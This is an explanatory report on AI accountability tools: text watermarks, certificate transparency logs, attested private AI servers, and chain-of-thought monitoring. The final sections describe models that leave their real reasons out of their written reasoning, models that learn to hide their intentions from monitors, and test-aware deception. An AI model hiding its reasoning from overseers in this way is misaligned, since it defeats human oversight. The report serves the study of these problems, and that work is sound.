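Anthropic uses a version of SynthID-Text for its Claude models. *How Claude's text watermark works* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that a key replaces the usual source of randomness and that the watermark contains nothing that identifies a user. Blopig notes that Anthropic has not disclosed its settings, and Anthropic's explanation gives no error rates.

Users cannot switch the watermark off, according to the law firm Barnes & Thornburg. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* lists 19 models that carry the watermark, from Claude Opus 3 to Claude Fable 5.2. The watermark may be unreliable on six of the older models if a developer changes certain settings.

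Anthropic also applies the watermark outside the EU because it doesn't yet have a lasting way to limit the watermark by region. Raschka questions this, since the software could in principle treat European users differently. A reader replied that a company cannot know where a text will end up. Raschka still finds the rule strict, and compares it to holding a drugmaker responsible because someone else might export its pills. But the reader has a practical point, since a watermark that covered only European users would miss a text generated in New York and published in Paris.

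The law and the watermark draw the line in different places. The law exempts some kinds of work, while the watermark simply appears wherever Claude has enough words to choose:

| What Claude does | Must Anthropic mark it? | Is the watermark likely to be detectable? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Writes a 1,000-word article | Yes | Yes |
| Summarises a report in 400 words | Yes | Probably |
| Translates a speech | No | Yes, because Claude chooses every word |
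| Corrects the grammar of a person's draft | No | Usually not, because it changes few words |
| Writes program code | No | Often not, because code leaves little choice outside the comments |
| Writes a 40-word reply | Not under the Code | No, because there is too little text |

Factual writing also leaves fewer word choices for a watermark to influence. After "Isaac Newton's most famous work was called Principia", only "Mathematica" is correct, so a watermark can't affect the choice.

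### What a mark shows

If a detector finds Claude's watermark in a text, Claude probably chose many of the words. The watermark doesn't show whose ideas the text expresses, whether it is true or whether a person has checked it. For example, if a Brazilian scientist wrote a paper in Portuguese and had Claude translate it, the English text would carry the watermark throughout, although all the research and reasoning were hers.

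Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) warns that press officers who use Claude to clean up, translate or format their own press releases could end up with marked documents. For translations this is very likely. For clean-up it depends on how much Claude rewrites, as the green-list example shows. Suppose a press release has 1,000 words and 62% of the words Claude chooses are green:

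- If Claude replaces 5% of the words, the detector should find about 506 green words. The z-score is 0.4, and chance would produce this in about one human text in three.
- If Claude replaces half of the words, the detector should find about 560. The z-score is 3.8, and chance would produce this about once in 13,000 texts.

The same arithmetic applies when a person edits Claude's draft. Light editing of a long text will usually leave enough of the pattern to detect, but a complete rewrite will remove it. Anthropic acknowledges this and adds that a text with every word replaced is arguably no longer AI-generated. That is true of the wording, but a rewritten text could keep all of Claude's arguments and invented facts.

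The absence of a mark is much weaker evidence. A person may have written the text, but it may also be too short for the mark to be detected, heavily edited, or written by another company's model, for which Anthropic's detector does not have the key. Models that people download and run themselves are harder to watermark, because the user controls the software that picks the words.

A watermark is therefore most useful for detecting AI text from people who make little or no effort to hide its origin. That still includes many people, such as a student who pastes in an answer or a website operator who publishes thousands of unread articles. A watermark will seldom stop a well-organised disinformation campaign, which can rewrite its texts or use a model without a watermark. Raschka points out, however, that removing a watermark thoroughly means changing many words and may make the text worse.

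### Does watermarking make the writing worse?

Anthropic's explanation of the watermark drew criticism from people who care about prose. 404 Media's *Anthropic’s Text Watermarking Proves AI Companies Do Not Care at All* argued that AI companies treat words as interchangeable and do not know how to judge the quality of writing. Other critics reasoned that influencing word choice makes text worse by definition.

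*The EU AI Act Newsletter #109* (Uuk, 2026) summarises the replies that the news site Euractiv collected. Kalina Bontcheva, who co-chaired the drafting of the Code, said that quality suffers only in very short texts and that the 200-token threshold, which the drafters discussed with major providers, addresses this. Her co-chair Dino Pedreschi agreed, and a Commission spokesperson also rejected the criticism.

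Claude already chose at random between words like "grey" and "overcast" before it had a watermark. With tournament sampling, the watermark changes the source of that randomness but not the odds. Critics are right that a good writer would object to choosing words this way, but their objection is to how language models write. They have a better case against the green-list method, which does change the odds.

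The test evidence is good but incomplete. Twenty million responses are enough to reveal even a small drop in satisfaction, but people who click a thumbs-up on a recipe or a work email are not judging its style. Anthropic says its own tests found no effect on creativity or readability, but gives no figures. A blind comparison of short stories, judged by experienced editors, would address the critics' concern more directly.

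### Signed metadata on files

Claude attaches a Content Credential, a signed record that Claude made or processed the file, to images and other supported files. The credential follows C2PA, an open standard named after the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity. Camera makers and photo-editing software use the same standard to record where a picture came from.

The note includes a digital fingerprint of the file, and the company signs the note with a private key. Anyone can check the signature with the matching public key, without relying on a statistical estimate. If someone alters the picture but leaves the old note in place, the picture's fingerprint no longer matches the one in the note. This makes a false credential much harder to produce than a false caption. A valid signature shows who issued the note and that the file has not changed since, but not that the picture is accurate.

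The note is also easy to lose. A screenshot doesn't copy it, and converting or resaving the file may remove it. Online platforms often remove metadata or fail to display it. In October 2025 the Washington Post uploaded to eight platforms a video made with OpenAI's Sora that had Content Credentials attached. Only YouTube told viewers that the video was not real footage, and it put the notice in a description that they had to open. That autumn the publication Indicator published 516 AI-generated posts on several large platforms, which labelled only about 30% of them.

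Both tests took place before Article 50 applied, so platforms may do better now. But the article's marking rule applies to the companies that provide AI systems, and the Commission only encourages platforms to preserve the marks. The Code calls for a second, hidden layer partly because metadata is fragile. Anthropic describes no hidden mark in Claude's images themselves, so a picture that has lost its credential may contain nothing to detect. The Code lets a company use a different technique if the company can prove to the authorities that the technique works at least as well.

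### Who can use the detectors

Anyone can check a file for Claude's credential with a free online tool, but Anthropic restricts access to the text detector, which is in private preview for regulators, law enforcement, the media, fact-checkers, independent researchers, educational organisations and European civil society groups. Some businesses that have to check their own Claude output can also use it. Everyone else can register their interest.

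The Code allows this restriction because text watermarks are less reliable than other marks and a layperson might misread a weak result. Unlimited access could also help people evade detection, since they could keep editing a text until the detector no longer recognised it. But the restriction puts some people at a disadvantage. For example, a university may be able to test a student's essay when the student cannot. The Code partly remedies this by requiring that whoever runs a test be able to download a signed record of the result. A student could ask for this record and have an independent researcher repeat the test.

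There is also no single detector for all AI text. Each company has its own key, so a fact-checker currently has to try one system after another, which takes time and makes mistakes more likely. If 20 detectors each gave a false alarm once in 1,000 texts, about 2% of human-written texts would set off at least one of them. Signatories have until 2 February 2027 to make their detectors work together, for example by adding a public marker to the content that identifies the right detector.

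A company can't recall a watermarked text once somebody has copied it, but it keeps the key needed to read the mark. The Code places some limits on the company's control over detection. A company that replaces its detector must make sure the new one recognises old marks, and one that stops offering its detector without a replacement must make it available to the authorities. Authorities can also request access to the marking and detection systems and to a company's compliance documents.

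Researchers with access to the detector can also measure its error rates, which Anthropic has not published. They can measure false alarms by testing it on texts from before 2020, which no Claude model can have written, and misses by testing it on new text from Claude. The results would show teachers and editors how much to trust a match.

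## Public logs that software must appear in before it is trusted

Certificate Transparency, the web's system for exposing false website certificates, keeps its records where anyone can read them. Engineers at Google designed it after a 2011 break-in at the Dutch company DigiNotar. By contrast, reading a text watermark requires the company's key, and only Tesla could readily find the data from the Key Largo crash.

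DigiNotar was a certificate authority, a company that issues certificates to websites. When a browser connects to google.com, the site presents a certificate, an authority's signed statement that a particular encryption key belongs to google.com. Browsers trust many authorities, and almost any of them can issue a certificate for any site, so an attacker needs to break into only one.

Hoogstraaten, Prins and colleagues investigated the break-in for the Dutch government. Their report, *Black Tulip* (2012), found that the intruder had compromised all eight of DigiNotar's certificate servers and issued at least 531 false certificates, the first on 10 July 2011. DigiNotar noticed the break-in on 19 July, revoked the false certificates it knew about and believed it had contained the problem. *Operation Black Tulip*, a paper from the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, reports that DigiNotar did not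 immediately tell its customers or the government.

DigiNotar had overlooked a fraudulent certificate for google.com. Someone used it to intercept traffic from about 300,000 internet addresses, 95% of them in Iran, which may have exposed people's emails and passwords. The certificate became public on 28 August, after Chrome warned a user in Iran about it. Chrome detected the fraud because it had a built-in list of the authorities allowed to certify Google's sites. Most other websites lacked this protection.

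Hoogstraaten and colleagues could not determine from DigiNotar's records how many other false certificates existed. The company kept its logs on the hacked servers, where the intruder had tampered with them, so the investigators could infer nothing from the absence of suspicious entries. Browser makers stopped trusting DigiNotar, and it went bankrupt.

### A receipt that browsers demand

Certificate Transparency moves the record out of the issuer's hands. DigiCert's *How Does Certificate Transparency Work?* describes the main steps:

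1. A website's operator asks an authority for a certificate, and the authority checks who the operator is.
2. The authority sends a draft of the certificate to a public log.
3. The log returns a signed and dated receipt.
4. The authority issues the certificate, usually with the receipt inside.
5. The browser looks for the receipt when it connects to the site.

Chrome and Safari refuse to trust a public certificate that has not been through this process, as the security company Encryption Consulting explains. An attacker therefore cannot use a false certificate against their users while keeping it secret. The designers intended this, and in *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0* Laurie, Langley and colleagues (2021) expected such refusals to effectively force authorities to log everything they issue. Authorities must disclose a certificate if they want these browsers to accept it, whereas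 an employer in New York can hide an unfavourable bias audit and keep using the software.

A false certificate still works after it is logged, until somebody notices it and the authority or the browser makers block it. Website owners therefore rely on monitors, which search the logs for new certificates for their sites. Anyone can set up a monitor, according to transparency.dev's *Certificate Transparency*. If browsers had required receipts in 2011, the intruder would have had to publish the google.com certificate before using it, and Google could have found it within a day or two instead of after seven weeks.

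### Finding one entry among a billion

The operator of a log could cheat too, by issuing a receipt for a certificate and then leaving it out of the log. A hash tree makes this detectable. A hash is a short fingerprint of data, here 32 bytes long, that changes completely if the data change at all. The log hashes every certificate, joins the hashes in pairs, hashes each pair, and repeats this until one hash, the root, is left. The root depends on every certificate in the log.

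Suppose a log holds eight certificates, A to H, and a checker wants proof that C is among them. The operator supplies the hashes of D, the pair AB and the group EFGH. The checker combines C's hash with D's to get the hash of CD, combines that with AB's to get the hash of ABCD, and combines that with EFGH's. If the result matches the published root, C is in the log. *Certificate Transparency* (Laurie, 2012), an early draft of the standard, calls the supplied hashes an audit path.

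Doubling the size of the log adds only one hash to the proof:

| Certificates in the log | Hashes in the proof | Size of the proof |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 8 | 3 | 96 bytes |
| 1,024 | 10 | 320 bytes |
| 1,048,576 | 20 | 640 bytes |
| 1,073,741,824 | 30 | 960 bytes |

A similar proof shows that today's tree still contains all of yesterday's entries in the same order. An operator who deleted an old entry could not produce this proof for anyone who had saved yesterday's root. Under *Certificate Transparency* (Laurie, 2013), the first published standard, anyone with a receipt can later demand proof that the certificate is in the log, and failure to provide it is evidence against the operator. An operator could still show one tree to a victim and another to everyone else, so people have to compare the roots they receive. Chrome also makes this harder by requiring receipts from more than one log.

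### Symantec and the cost of getting caught

In September 2015 Google found in the logs a certificate for google.com that it had never requested. Thawte, a certificate authority owned by the security company Symantec, had issued it. Symantec said that employees had created it for an internal test, and it reported 23 such certificates. Google found more in the logs within minutes. Symantec looked again and found another 164 for existing domains and 2,458 for domains that nobody had registered.

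At the time, Chrome required receipts only for certificates issued after the most thorough identity checks, but Google required Symantec to log all its new certificates from June 2016. In January 2017 an independent researcher, Andrew Ayer, found more improperly issued certificates in the logs. Google's investigation grew to cover at least 30,000 certificates issued over several years. Symantec called this exaggerated and said 127 were improperly issued. Chrome stopped trusting Symantec's existing certificates in stages during 2018, and Symantec sold its certificate business to DigiCert for $950 million and a stake of about 30%.

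Symantec's certificates were worthless if browsers rejected them, so it lost its place in the market without a court case or a fine. The penalty was far larger than any New York can impose over a missing bias audit. But relying on browsers to enforce the rules also gave a great deal of power to Google, which made the leading browser, operated a log and was one of the companies Symantec had wronged. Public logs limited this power somewhat, since anyone could check the certificates Google complained about.

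The logs help only if someone reads them. From February 2024 to August 2025, the Croatian certificate authority Fina issued 12 certificates without permission for 1.1.1.1, the address of a widely used service run by the internet company Cloudflare. The certificates were in public logs but went unnoticed until September 2025. Cloudflare, which operates logs itself, admitted that its monitoring had failed. The damage was probably small, because Chrome, Safari and Firefox did not trust Fina.

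### From certificates to AI servers

People who send private messages to an AI service cannot see which software receives them, a problem similar to the DigiNotar one. Apple introduced Private Cloud Compute in 2024 to address this problem for AI requests too demanding for an iPhone. Apple promises that its servers delete each request after answering it and that its staff can never read the contents.

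Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* explains how the phone checks part of this promise. Apple records the hashes of all the software on its servers in a public append-only log. When a server starts, its security hardware hashes the software that is loading and signs the hashes with a protected key, producing a hardware attestation. The phone compares this attestation with the log and encrypts the request so that only servers with listed software can read it. Apple could install unlisted software, but the phone would not send it any data.

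Apple also publishes the software itself, up to 90 days after the log entry. Until it does, outsiders can see that a new version exists but can't examine it. Researchers can run the published software in a simulated server on a Mac, and Apple pays between $50,000 and $1 million for important flaws, according to SecurityWeek's *Apple Opens Private Cloud Compute for Public Security Inspection*.

Other companies have built similar systems. Meta's Private Processing summarises WhatsApp messages, and Meta's *Building Private Processing for AI tools on WhatsApp* (2025) requires that tampering either shut the system down or become "publicly discoverable". Google followed with Private AI Compute in November 2025. In June 2026 Apple extended its own system to Google's data centres, where it uses chips from Intel, NVIDIA and Google. The next month Apple began asking users for permission before sending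 their data there, as MacDailyNews' *Apple intros permission popup for AI features sending data to Google Cloud* (2026) reported.

| System | Who makes the hardware | What outsiders can check |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Apple's original servers | Apple | The log and the published software |
| WhatsApp's Private Processing | AMD and NVIDIA | A log kept by Cloudflare, though some of the software is not open source |
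| Google's Private AI Compute, as of November 2025 | AMD and Google | Published hashes, but not the running system unless Google grants access |

Anderson, Bakos Lang and colleagues spent 100 working days reviewing Google's system. They concluded in *Private AI Compute in the Cloud* (2025) that only Google, and auditors it let in, could verify whether someone had compromised the servers. Google told them it planned to let outside experts inspect the attestations. It has since added a memory that persists across a user's devices, according to Google DeepMind's *Advancing Private AI Compute with secure, server-side memory* (2026). Outside inspection is now more important, because a server that stores data can expose more than one that deletes each request.

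### What researchers found inside

An attestation covers only what the hardware measures. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) describes 28 problems that the security company found before WhatsApp's system launched, eight of them severe. The most serious flaws came from things the hardware didn't measure. In one case, the server loaded some settings after the hardware had taken its measurements. A malicious insider at Meta could have used those settings to copy users' messages, and the attestation would still have looked valid.

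Apple's system had a similar gap, and Apple paid the researcher who found it $150,000, according to Sentry's *Beyond Prompt Injection* (2026). Cyber Security News' *Apple Private Cloud Compute Flaw Enables Root File Writes* reports that attestation did not cover certain files that affected how the server kept logs, so a modified server could look identical to a clean one. In a simulated server, the researcher sent information about requests, such as their length, to an outside computer. He did not test the flaw on Apple's live servers, and Apple has fixed it. He found the flaw with research tools that Apple had published, which is good evidence that opening the system to outsiders works.

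Entries in an append-only log can't be removed, so software with known flaws stays listed. Bakos Lang, Bottinelli and colleagues (2025), in *Security and Privacy Assessment*, found that an attacker could have kept running an old, vulnerable version of WhatsApp's server software indefinitely. The phone therefore has to check that a version is both listed and current. Meta fixed this flaw. It also fully resolved 16 of the 28 problems in Trail of Bits' audit before launch, partly resolved four others, and published its reasons for leaving eight minor ones.

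Dittmar, Stephan and colleagues (2026) reverse-engineered the phone and Mac software for *Unlocking Apple's Private Cloud Compute*, the most independent study of Apple's system. They confirmed that the software uses the protocol Apple describes. But the servers accepted access tokens meant for one use between two and five times, and skipped a signature check that is in Apple's published source code. Neither flaw let the researchers read anyone's requests, but the skipped check is worrying because it means that someone who reads the source code can be wrong about what the servers do. Outsiders can't check this by building the software from source and comparing hashes, because Apple releases only part of the code. Apple clarified its documentation in response but didn't change the checks.

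### The model behind the log entry

A researcher can examine the published software to work out whether it deletes requests. Predicting how the language model inside will behave is much harder, because that depends on billions of numbers that nobody can read like ordinary code. Dittmar and colleagues therefore had to test the model from outside, which Apple offered no way to do. They switched off security protections on a Mac, built their own chat program and collected access tokens from several devices to get around Apple's usage limits.

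In one test, researchers gave the model identical CVs under names associated with different demographic groups and asked it to pick a candidate. It declined because the qualifications were the same. When they made it choose, it always picked the first candidate on the list, whatever the name. An employer would want to know this, and no log entry or attestation could have revealed it. But a log can help with such tests by showing whether the model people use today is still the one the researchers tested.

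### Trusting the chip

Attestation replaces trust in a company's software with trust in whoever makes the hardware. Anderson and colleagues point out that the designers of a chip can always add a hidden way to extract data. Computing on encrypted data would avoid this, but they judge it many orders of magnitude too slow for AI. Google's Private AI Compute strongly protects users' data from a rogue employee, but Google as a company could still access the data because it designs the AI chips and runs the servers.

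Someone with physical access to a server may be able to forge attestations without the chipmaker's help. In October 2025 academic researchers presented an attack called TEE.fail, which uses a device costing less than $1,000, placed between a server's processor and its memory. They extracted a signing key from an Intel machine and used it to forge attestations. Chipmakers generally don't promise protection against this kind of attack, even though attestation is supposed to remove the need to trust the data centre operator's staff, who have the easiest physical access.

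Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* describes two safeguards for the servers in Google's data centres. Apple keeps an append-only ledger of every machine in the system, so an attacker cannot quietly add one. For parts that could leak user data, the attestation must rest on at least two independent vendors, so a stolen key from one vendor would not be enough. For its own servers, Apple photographs the components in high resolution before sealing each machine, and an outside observer monitors later checks. Apple's *SOC 3* (2026) contains an audit report by Ernst & Young on how Apple sets up its servers. Users therefore depend on a conventional audit of Apple's own account of its controls as well as on the cryptography.

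### Attested tests and cryptographic proofs

The same protected hardware could make safety tests easier to check. In *Attestable Audits* (2025), Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues proposed running the tests inside it. The developer loads the model, the auditor loads the test questions, and neither sees the other's material. The hardware then signs a statement containing the score and hashes of the model and the questions. Their prototype ran standard benchmarks on Meta's Llama 3.1.

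If the servers behind a product attested to the same model hash as the tested model, a reader of the system card would know that the published score belongs to the model on sale. The reader would still have to judge whether the test was good, and a model that recognises tests could behave just as deceptively inside protected hardware.

Cryptographic proofs remove the need to trust the chip. The developer first publishes a commitment, which works like a hash of the model and fixes it without revealing it. The developer then turns the model's calculation into a huge set of equations, and the checker tests random combinations of them. A false result would fail almost any such test, so a short proof is enough. The cost falls mainly on the developer:

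| Method | What it establishes | Measured cost |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Attestation on an NVIDIA H100 chip (Zhu and colleagues, 2024) | Listed software produced the answer | Less than 7% extra time for most queries |
| TOPLOC (Ong and colleagues, 2025) | A known model produced the answer | 258 bytes for every 32 tokens; the checker needs the model and must redo some of the work |
| zkLLM (Sun, Li and Zhang, 2024) | A secret but fixed model produced the answer | Up to 15 minutes for a model with 13 billion parameters, and a proof under 200 kilobytes |
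| Kaizen (Abbaszadeh and colleagues, 2024) | A model resulted from training on a fixed dataset | 15 minutes for each training step of a model with 10 million parameters |

The calculation in the zkLLM experiment would take about a second at most without a proof, so the proof makes it at least hundreds of times slower. That is too slow for a chatbot but might be acceptable for a few disputed decisions, such as a rejected loan. Proofs of training are much further from practical use. At Kaizen's speed, proving 10,000 training steps would take 104 days, and frontier models are many thousands of times larger than the model Kaizen was tested on.

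Repeating only part of the training takes less computing than repeating all of it. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud proposed in 2023 that developers save copies of a model during training, along with a record of the data used between them. A checker picks some of the segments between copies at random and repeats the training for each. If a developer has falsified 50 of 1,000 segments, a checker who repeats 60 has about a 95% chance of catching at least one, using 6% of the original computing. A developer who falsified a single segment would escape detection 94% of the time. The checker also has to see the data, or do the work inside hardware that both sides trust.

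These methods could eventually help the novelist who wants to know whether a company trained on her book, which today's data summaries are too vague to show. The company could sort the hashes of all its training documents, build a tree from them and publish the root. To prove that her text is absent, it would show the two neighbouring entries that her book's hash would fall between. For a billion documents, the two audit paths would take up less than two kilobytes. But this would prove only that the exact text is missing from the company's list. She would also need proof that the company trained the model on that list and nothing else, which is harder to produce.

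## Model reasoning and internals as evidence of why a model acted

A cryptographic proof can establish which model produced an answer, but not why the model gave it. To find out why, people can read the reasoning a model writes before it answers, build models whose decisions have to pass through readable concepts, or experiment on a model's internal workings. All of these methods can yield faithful explanations, meaning ones that reflect what actually caused the output, but they can also yield explanations that are convincing and unfaithful.

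### The hint experiment

Most leading models write out their reasoning, which researchers call a chain of thought, before they answer. Nobody has to decide each time to record this text, so it works as a built-in mechanism. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) reports OpenAI's statement that its system for monitoring chains of thought would probably have caught the agents that broke into Hugging Face if it had been running.

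Such monitoring depends on the text reflecting the model's actual reasons. Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether it does in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025):

1. They asked a model a multiple-choice question and noted its answer.
2. They asked the same question again with a hint that pointed to one of the options. In one version, the prompt mentioned that a Stanford professor thought the answer was A.
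3. They kept the cases in which the model switched to the hinted option.
4. They checked whether its reasoning mentioned relying on the hint.

Only the hint had changed, so apart from some random switches, which the researchers corrected for, a switch showed that the hint had influenced the answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. For the more troubling hints, such as a message implying that someone had obtained the answer without authorisation, the figures were 20% and 29%. Both models wrote more, on average, when they left out the hint, so brevity doesn't explain the omissions.

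With rates this low, a reader can infer very little from reasoning that doesn't mention a hint. Suppose a model uses a hint in half of its answers and never mentions one it didn't use. At Claude 3.7 Sonnet's rate, the lack of a mention lowers the chance that the model used a hint only from 50% to 43%.

### What newer tests found

Results since then have varied widely. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) cites a study by Young that tested 12 models whose weights anyone can download. Their faithfulness ranged from 39.7% to 89.9%, and training method predicted it better than model size did.

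OpenAI's tests of GPT-6 Astra include a version of the hint experiment. A second model reads Astra's reasoning and judges whether a planted change, such as a hint, affected the answer. In other tests, it must identify which steps Astra took to solve a problem, or whether Astra was trying to cheat on a coding task. OpenAI's score multiplies the share of real cases the second model detects by the share of other cases it correctly rules out, so detecting 80% and ruling out 90% gives 0.72.

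By this measure, OpenAI found Astra's reasoning less informative than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, at most reasoning lengths, mainly because Astra wrote less and more often wrote nothing or almost nothing. The gap narrowed for longer pieces of reasoning but remained on some tests. In health questions about the influence of a patient's opinion, the planted information shifted Astra's answers, while its reasoning gave a justification that looked independent of that information. Yet Astra's final answers to these questions cited the planted information more often than GPT-5.6 Sol's did, so an investigator who read only the reasoning could have missed an influence that the answer disclosed.

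Other developers have reported problems too. Davies and Bearman note that Anthropic's audits consistently find some unfaithful reasoning, though less of it in more powerful models. Google DeepMind has described Gemini 4 Argon as harder to monitor than its earlier models, but still found the model's reasoning legible and informative.

Hint tests also become less useful as models improve, because a better model falls for fewer hints and leaves researchers with fewer cases to study. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, therefore asked whether an explanation helps someone predict what the model will do next. In one of their tasks, a model decides whether a patient has heart disease and explains its decision. A second model then predicts the decision for a similar patient, once without the explanation and once with it. The researchers measured how much of the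 possible improvement the explanation delivered:

gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If the predictions are right 70% of the time without the explanation and 79% with it, the gain is 0.09 / 0.30, or 30%.

Across 18 models and 7,000 pairs of cases, the gain ranged from 11% to 37%. A model's explanation of its own decision helped more than one written by another model, even a stronger one, which suggests that models have some information about themselves that outsiders lack. But 5% to 15% of the explanations were so misleading that all five predicting models got the next case wrong. In one example, GPT-5.2 had to decide whether a car should go straight and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It chose to go straight and explained that it would avoid taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it chose to swerve,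 which again killed the men.

These results are more encouraging than those of the hint experiment, but they concern short yes-or-no decisions by models older than Astra. An explanation that improves predictions by a third of the possible amount also leaves much of the cause unexplained.

### When a model needs its reasoning

How much a reader can learn from written reasoning depends partly on whether the model needed to write it. A language model passes each token through a fixed number of layers, which limits how many sequential steps it can carry out before producing the next token. The text it has written then becomes input for further steps. If a model can carry out 20 steps at a time and a task takes 200, it has to write down intermediate results, so a reader can see part of the actual calculation. If the task takes only 10 steps, the model can choose an answer before writing a justification.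 *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* reports that Esakkiraja and colleagues showed in 2026 that models do sometimes decide before they reason.

In *When Chain of Thought is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* (2025), Scott Emmons and colleagues at Google DeepMind found that models had a much harder time concealing a harmful aim when the task was too difficult to do without written reasoning.

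One of Anthropic's results seems to point the other way. In the hint experiment, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's rate of mentioning hints was 44% lower on graduate-level science questions than on easier general ones. But the hint supplied an answer, so the model could respond without reasoning about the science. A hard question therefore doesn't guarantee that the stated reasoning shows how the model reached its answer if the model has found a shortcut.

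The argument has a more serious weakness, which is that a model may need to write without the words describing what it computes. Davies and Bearman list this among three ways in which reasoning can be unfaithful, and give a test for each:

| Problem | Test |
| --- | --- |
| The model settles on an answer and then writes a justification | Plant a cue that changes the answer, and check whether the reasoning mentions it |
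| Writing gives the model room to compute, but the words do not describe the computation | Alter or remove steps, and check whether the answer changes as expected |
| The exact wording carries information that a reader would not notice | Reword the reasoning without changing its meaning, and check whether performance drops |

The test in the second row can also show which part of the reasoning affects the answer. One study cited in *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* found that corrupting a step stopped affecting the answer about 70% to 85% of the way through the text. The last part of a long explanation may therefore mostly present an answer that is already settled.

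Training can weaken the link between a model's reasoning and its answers. Developers commonly reward models for correct answers, regardless of the reasoning. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* cites an experiment in which this lowered faithfulness by 10 to 14 percentage points without hurting accuracy. Chen and colleagues had found that faithfulness rose at first with similar training but levelled off at 28% on general questions and 20% on hard science ones. Penalising a model for suspicious-looking reasoning is riskier. Davies and Bearman warn that the model may learn to leave its intentions out of the text instead of changing its behaviour. OpenAI is fairly confident that it put no significant direct pressure of this kind on Astra.

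Developers also have a commercial reason to let models do more of their work internally, because long written reasoning takes time and computing power. When OpenAI prevented Astra from reasoning in writing, the model could still do far more than earlier models, including tasks that required an immediate numerical answer. Tests by the UK's AI Security Institute suggest that the length of task a model can complete without written reasoning may have grown about tenfold. If so, Astra can do many tasks without the written reasoning an earlier model needed, which makes its written reasoning on those tasks less reliable as evidence of why it acted. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) concludes that auditors need techniques beyond reading the chain of thought.

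### Decisions made from named concepts

A concept bottleneck model computes its decision from its explanation, so the explanation cannot differ from the basis for the decision in the same way. Pang Wei Koh and colleagues developed the idea in *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020). One part of the model turns the input x, such as an X-ray, into scores for named concepts, c = g(x). Another part calculates the output from those scores alone, y = f(c), so the image can affect the output only through the concept scores.

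Koh and colleagues used X-rays of knees with osteoarthritis. In this simplified example with invented numbers, the model grades severity from 0 to 4 by multiplying each concept score by a fixed weight and adding up the results. It has read the joint space as badly narrowed. A radiologist notices that the patient's knee was at the wrong angle, which made the gap look smaller, and lowers that score from 0.9 to 0.1:

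| Concept | Weight | Model's score | Contribution | Contribution after correction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Narrowed joint space | 1.5 | 0.9 | 1.35 | 0.15 |
| Bone spurs | 1.5 | 0.8 | 1.20 | 1.20 |
| Hardened bone | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Severity | | | 2.75 | 1.55 |

The rounded grade falls from 3 to 2. The radiologist can see how much the narrowing mattered and can fix the mistake without retraining the model. She couldn't do this with a chatbot's written reasoning, because correcting a sentence might have no effect on the answer.

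In Koh and colleagues' tests, the bottleneck model graded knees about as accurately as an ordinary network. Correcting two concepts for each X-ray reduced the bottleneck model's typical error from more than 0.4 to about 0.3 of a grade. On the harder task of identifying bird species, readability reduced accuracy. The best bottleneck model was wrong about 20% of the time, compared with 17.5% for the ordinary network.

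The guarantee covers only the step from concepts to answer. The part that reads the X-ray is still an ordinary neural network, and it could base its "bone spurs" score on something other than the bone. Andrei Margeloiu and colleagues found in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (2021) that the concept scores often did not depend on the relevant part of the image.

### Leakage

A concept score can also carry information about things other than the named concept, which researchers call leakage. Suppose one hospital treats sicker patients and its X-ray machine leaves a faint mark on every image. The model might learn to give "hardened bone" a score of 0.23 on that hospital's images and 0.21 on others. A radiologist would read both scores as "probably not hardened", but the second part of the model could use the difference to raise the severity grade for that hospital's patients.

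In *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (2021), Anita Mahinpei and colleagues trained a model to tell whether a handwritten digit was odd or even using only two concepts, whether the digit was a 4 and whether it was a 5. They left 4s and 5s out of the data, so the true answer to both questions was always no. The model should have done no better than chance, but it was right about 69% of the time because its exact scores for the two concepts still contained traces of the digit's shape.

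An auditor can look for leakage in several ways:

- Round every score to yes or no. A large fall in accuracy suggests that the fractions carried extra information, though rounding also discards genuine uncertainty about borderline cases.
- Replace the model's scores with accurate labels from experts and retrain the second part. If the labels allow a correct diagnosis 80% of the time and the model's own scores allow 88%, the additional information must have come from something other than the named concepts.
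- Try to predict something that should be absent, such as the hospital, from the concept scores. If the scores identify the hospital better than the experts' labels do, they are leaking.
- Correct the concepts one at a time. If true values make the answers worse, the corrections may be wiping out information on which the model relied.

The simplest remedy is to allow only yes-or-no concepts, which leaves less room for hidden information but can reduce accuracy. Designers can also add a separate channel for information the named concepts don't capture, so that an auditor can measure how much the model relies on it.

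### Language models built to be readable

A model that reads knee X-rays needs about ten concepts, but a language model may need many thousands. In *Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models* (2025), Chung-En Sun and colleagues inserted a layer of named concepts into existing language models. On tasks such as sorting reviews into positive and negative, their models matched and occasionally beat ordinary ones. Writing on any subject is much harder, so this doesn't show that a general chatbot could use the same method without losing quality.

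In February 2026 the company Guide Labs released a more ambitious model, Steerling-8B, which has 8 billion parameters. It predicts through about 33,000 named concepts, about 100,000 more discovered during training, and a leftover channel. Guide Labs reports that the concepts supply more than 84% of the contribution to each token and that the model has about 90% of the ability of existing models. That is a modest loss of ability for a first attempt. But people still have to work out what the discovered concepts mean, and up to 16% of the contribution comes through the leftover channel, which could also contain an important reason for the model's output.

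In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI researchers forced almost all the connections in a small language model to zero, so that each part could interact with only a few others. They then looked for the smallest group of parts, or circuit, that could do a given task, rather than choosing concepts in advance. One task was to close quoted text in a computer program with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The circuit for this was small enough to draw. One part detects that a quotation has begun, another records whether the mark was single or double, and a later part copies the right one to the end.

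The researchers tested the circuit they had drawn by disabling parts of the model. The model could still do the task with everything outside the circuit disabled, but it failed when they disabled only the circuit. Among models with the same general ability, the circuits in sparse models were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary ones.

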